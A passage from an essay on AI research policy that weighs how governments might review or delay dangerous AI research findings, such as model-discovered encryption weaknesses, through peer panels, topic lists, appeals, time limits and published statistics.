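This argument is convincing for the short term and a narrow subject, but it leaves out foreign laboratories, most researchers who write ordinary machine learning papers, and anyone who can make a similar finding with a public model, as happened with HAWK. In the invented example of ten groups, if a government pressured five into complying, there would still be a 67% chance that at least one of the other five made the finding within a year.

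Pressure may also reduce the information that officials receive. Matishak and Martin reported that the US government knew about the encryption weaknesses because the companies had disclosed them. If every disclosure led to a pause, companies would have a reason to look less closely for dangerous abilities or to interpret doubtful results as harmless. A government could test the models itself, but it would have more trouble detecting individual findings, especially if only a few employees understood them.

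Reuters' sources said that the pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers. One said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because the 90 days refer to the general ability of models and the pause affected one field of research. But if experts leave in frustration, the company also loses their expertise, and they may join an employer that the government cannot influence as easily.

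So a government can manage without agreement among researchers about the danger, as long as enough people cooperate. More people have to cooperate as the necessary models and skills spread. People sometimes cooperate with a decision they dislike if they consider the procedure fair, so the design of the review matters.

### Designs that need less agreement

Five features could make a review easier for a divided field to accept. The table begins with those that need the most agreement.

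| Design | What researchers would have to accept | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewers with government advice | The reviewers' fairness and the officials' honesty | Peers cannot check advice that rests on classified evidence |
| Narrow subject list | That a few named topics are dangerous | Some dangerous advances look harmless or belong to no listed topic |
| Appeals | The independence of whoever hears them | Authors cannot answer evidence they are not allowed to see |
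| Time limits | A short wait | Some defences take years |
| Published statistics | Nothing about the danger itself | In a small field, even a total can reveal a discovery |

In a review by peers, officials would explain what adversaries are trying to do, and independent researchers would decide what to recommend. This might suit the many researchers who trust scientific associations more than they trust the military. It also needs the most active help from researchers, who must give their time and put their reputations behind the decisions. Organisers could recruit critics of secrecy, whose agreement to delay a paper would carry more weight with other critics.

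Peer reviewers without security clearances would have to take some of the officials' advice on trust. If they always followed it, the government would be making the decision in their name. Giving them clearances would solve that problem but exclude many foreign experts, and the cleared reviewers could not fully explain their decisions to colleagues. Officials could declassify a conclusion, for example that a hostile state is working on a particular attack, without revealing its source, but the reviewers still could not judge how good the evidence was.

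With a narrow list, authors would know in advance whether the rules applied to them, and most would never have to deal with a reviewer. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 papers in the earlier example concern listed topics, and that these include 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. The same screen would flag about 10 harmless papers instead of 1,000, and catch seven or eight dangerous ones instead of nine or ten. Many people who disagree about AI research in general might accept that trade-off.

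A narrow list of topics for review would not satisfy researchers who fear general progress in AI, because a list that covered every method of making AI more capable would no longer be narrow. Officials could add topics as new dangers appeared, but critics of government control would see each addition as proof that the powers were expanding. A rule that removed topics automatically unless reviewers renewed them might reassure these critics. The list would still be most likely to miss topics that nobody had yet recognised as dangerous.

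People can accept a system whose first decisions they distrust if they can appeal those decisions. Appeals would be especially useful if screening flagged a hundred harmless papers for every dangerous one. The appeals body would need to be independent of the officials who advised on the first decision. It would also need to act quickly, because a researcher who wins after a year may already have lost credit for the discovery.

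Secret evidence is a harder problem than delay. An advocate with a security clearance could see the evidence and argue for the author, but the author still couldn't see it and point out mistakes that only a specialist would notice. Appeals also correct only mistaken rejections, because an author whose dangerous paper is approved has no reason to appeal. A government could partly make up for this by rechecking a random sample of approved papers.

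If a review has a time limit, researchers only have to accept a delay, without agreeing that anyone may suppress their work. A time limit also reduces the harm done when some groups stay outside the review. If five of the ten groups in the earlier example do so, the chance that one of them makes the finding falls from 67% over a year to about 24% over three months (1 − 0.8^(5/4)), assuming that the risk is constant through the year.

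The rule for what happens at the deadline matters most when reviewers disagree. An evenly split panel cannot keep a paper secret if extending the delay requires a majority vote, but it can block the paper indefinitely if releasing it requires one. Opponents of secrecy would find the first rule much easier to accept. But three months would not be enough to replace the encryption in millions of devices, and some misuses have no good defence. Reviewers could extend the delay in such cases if they gave new reasons each time. After several extensions, authors might see little difference between a delay and a ban.

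Officials can publish statistics without settling any argument about risk. They could report how many papers they received, how many they delayed and for how long, and how many appeals succeeded. Researchers could then check whether restrictions were rare, as supporters promised, or common, as critics feared. Neither side can check this while the administration keeps its current supervision of models secret, and VandeHei writes that the reason for the secrecy is not entirely clear.

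A count of delayed papers would not show whether the decisions to delay them were right, because nobody would see the attacks that a delay had prevented. An adversary could also learn from it. If the number of delayed cryptography papers rose from zero to three in one quarter, a foreign intelligence service would know that somebody had found something sensitive. Officials could combine several fields and publish the totals a year late, but then the public might not notice a sharp rise in restrictions on one field.
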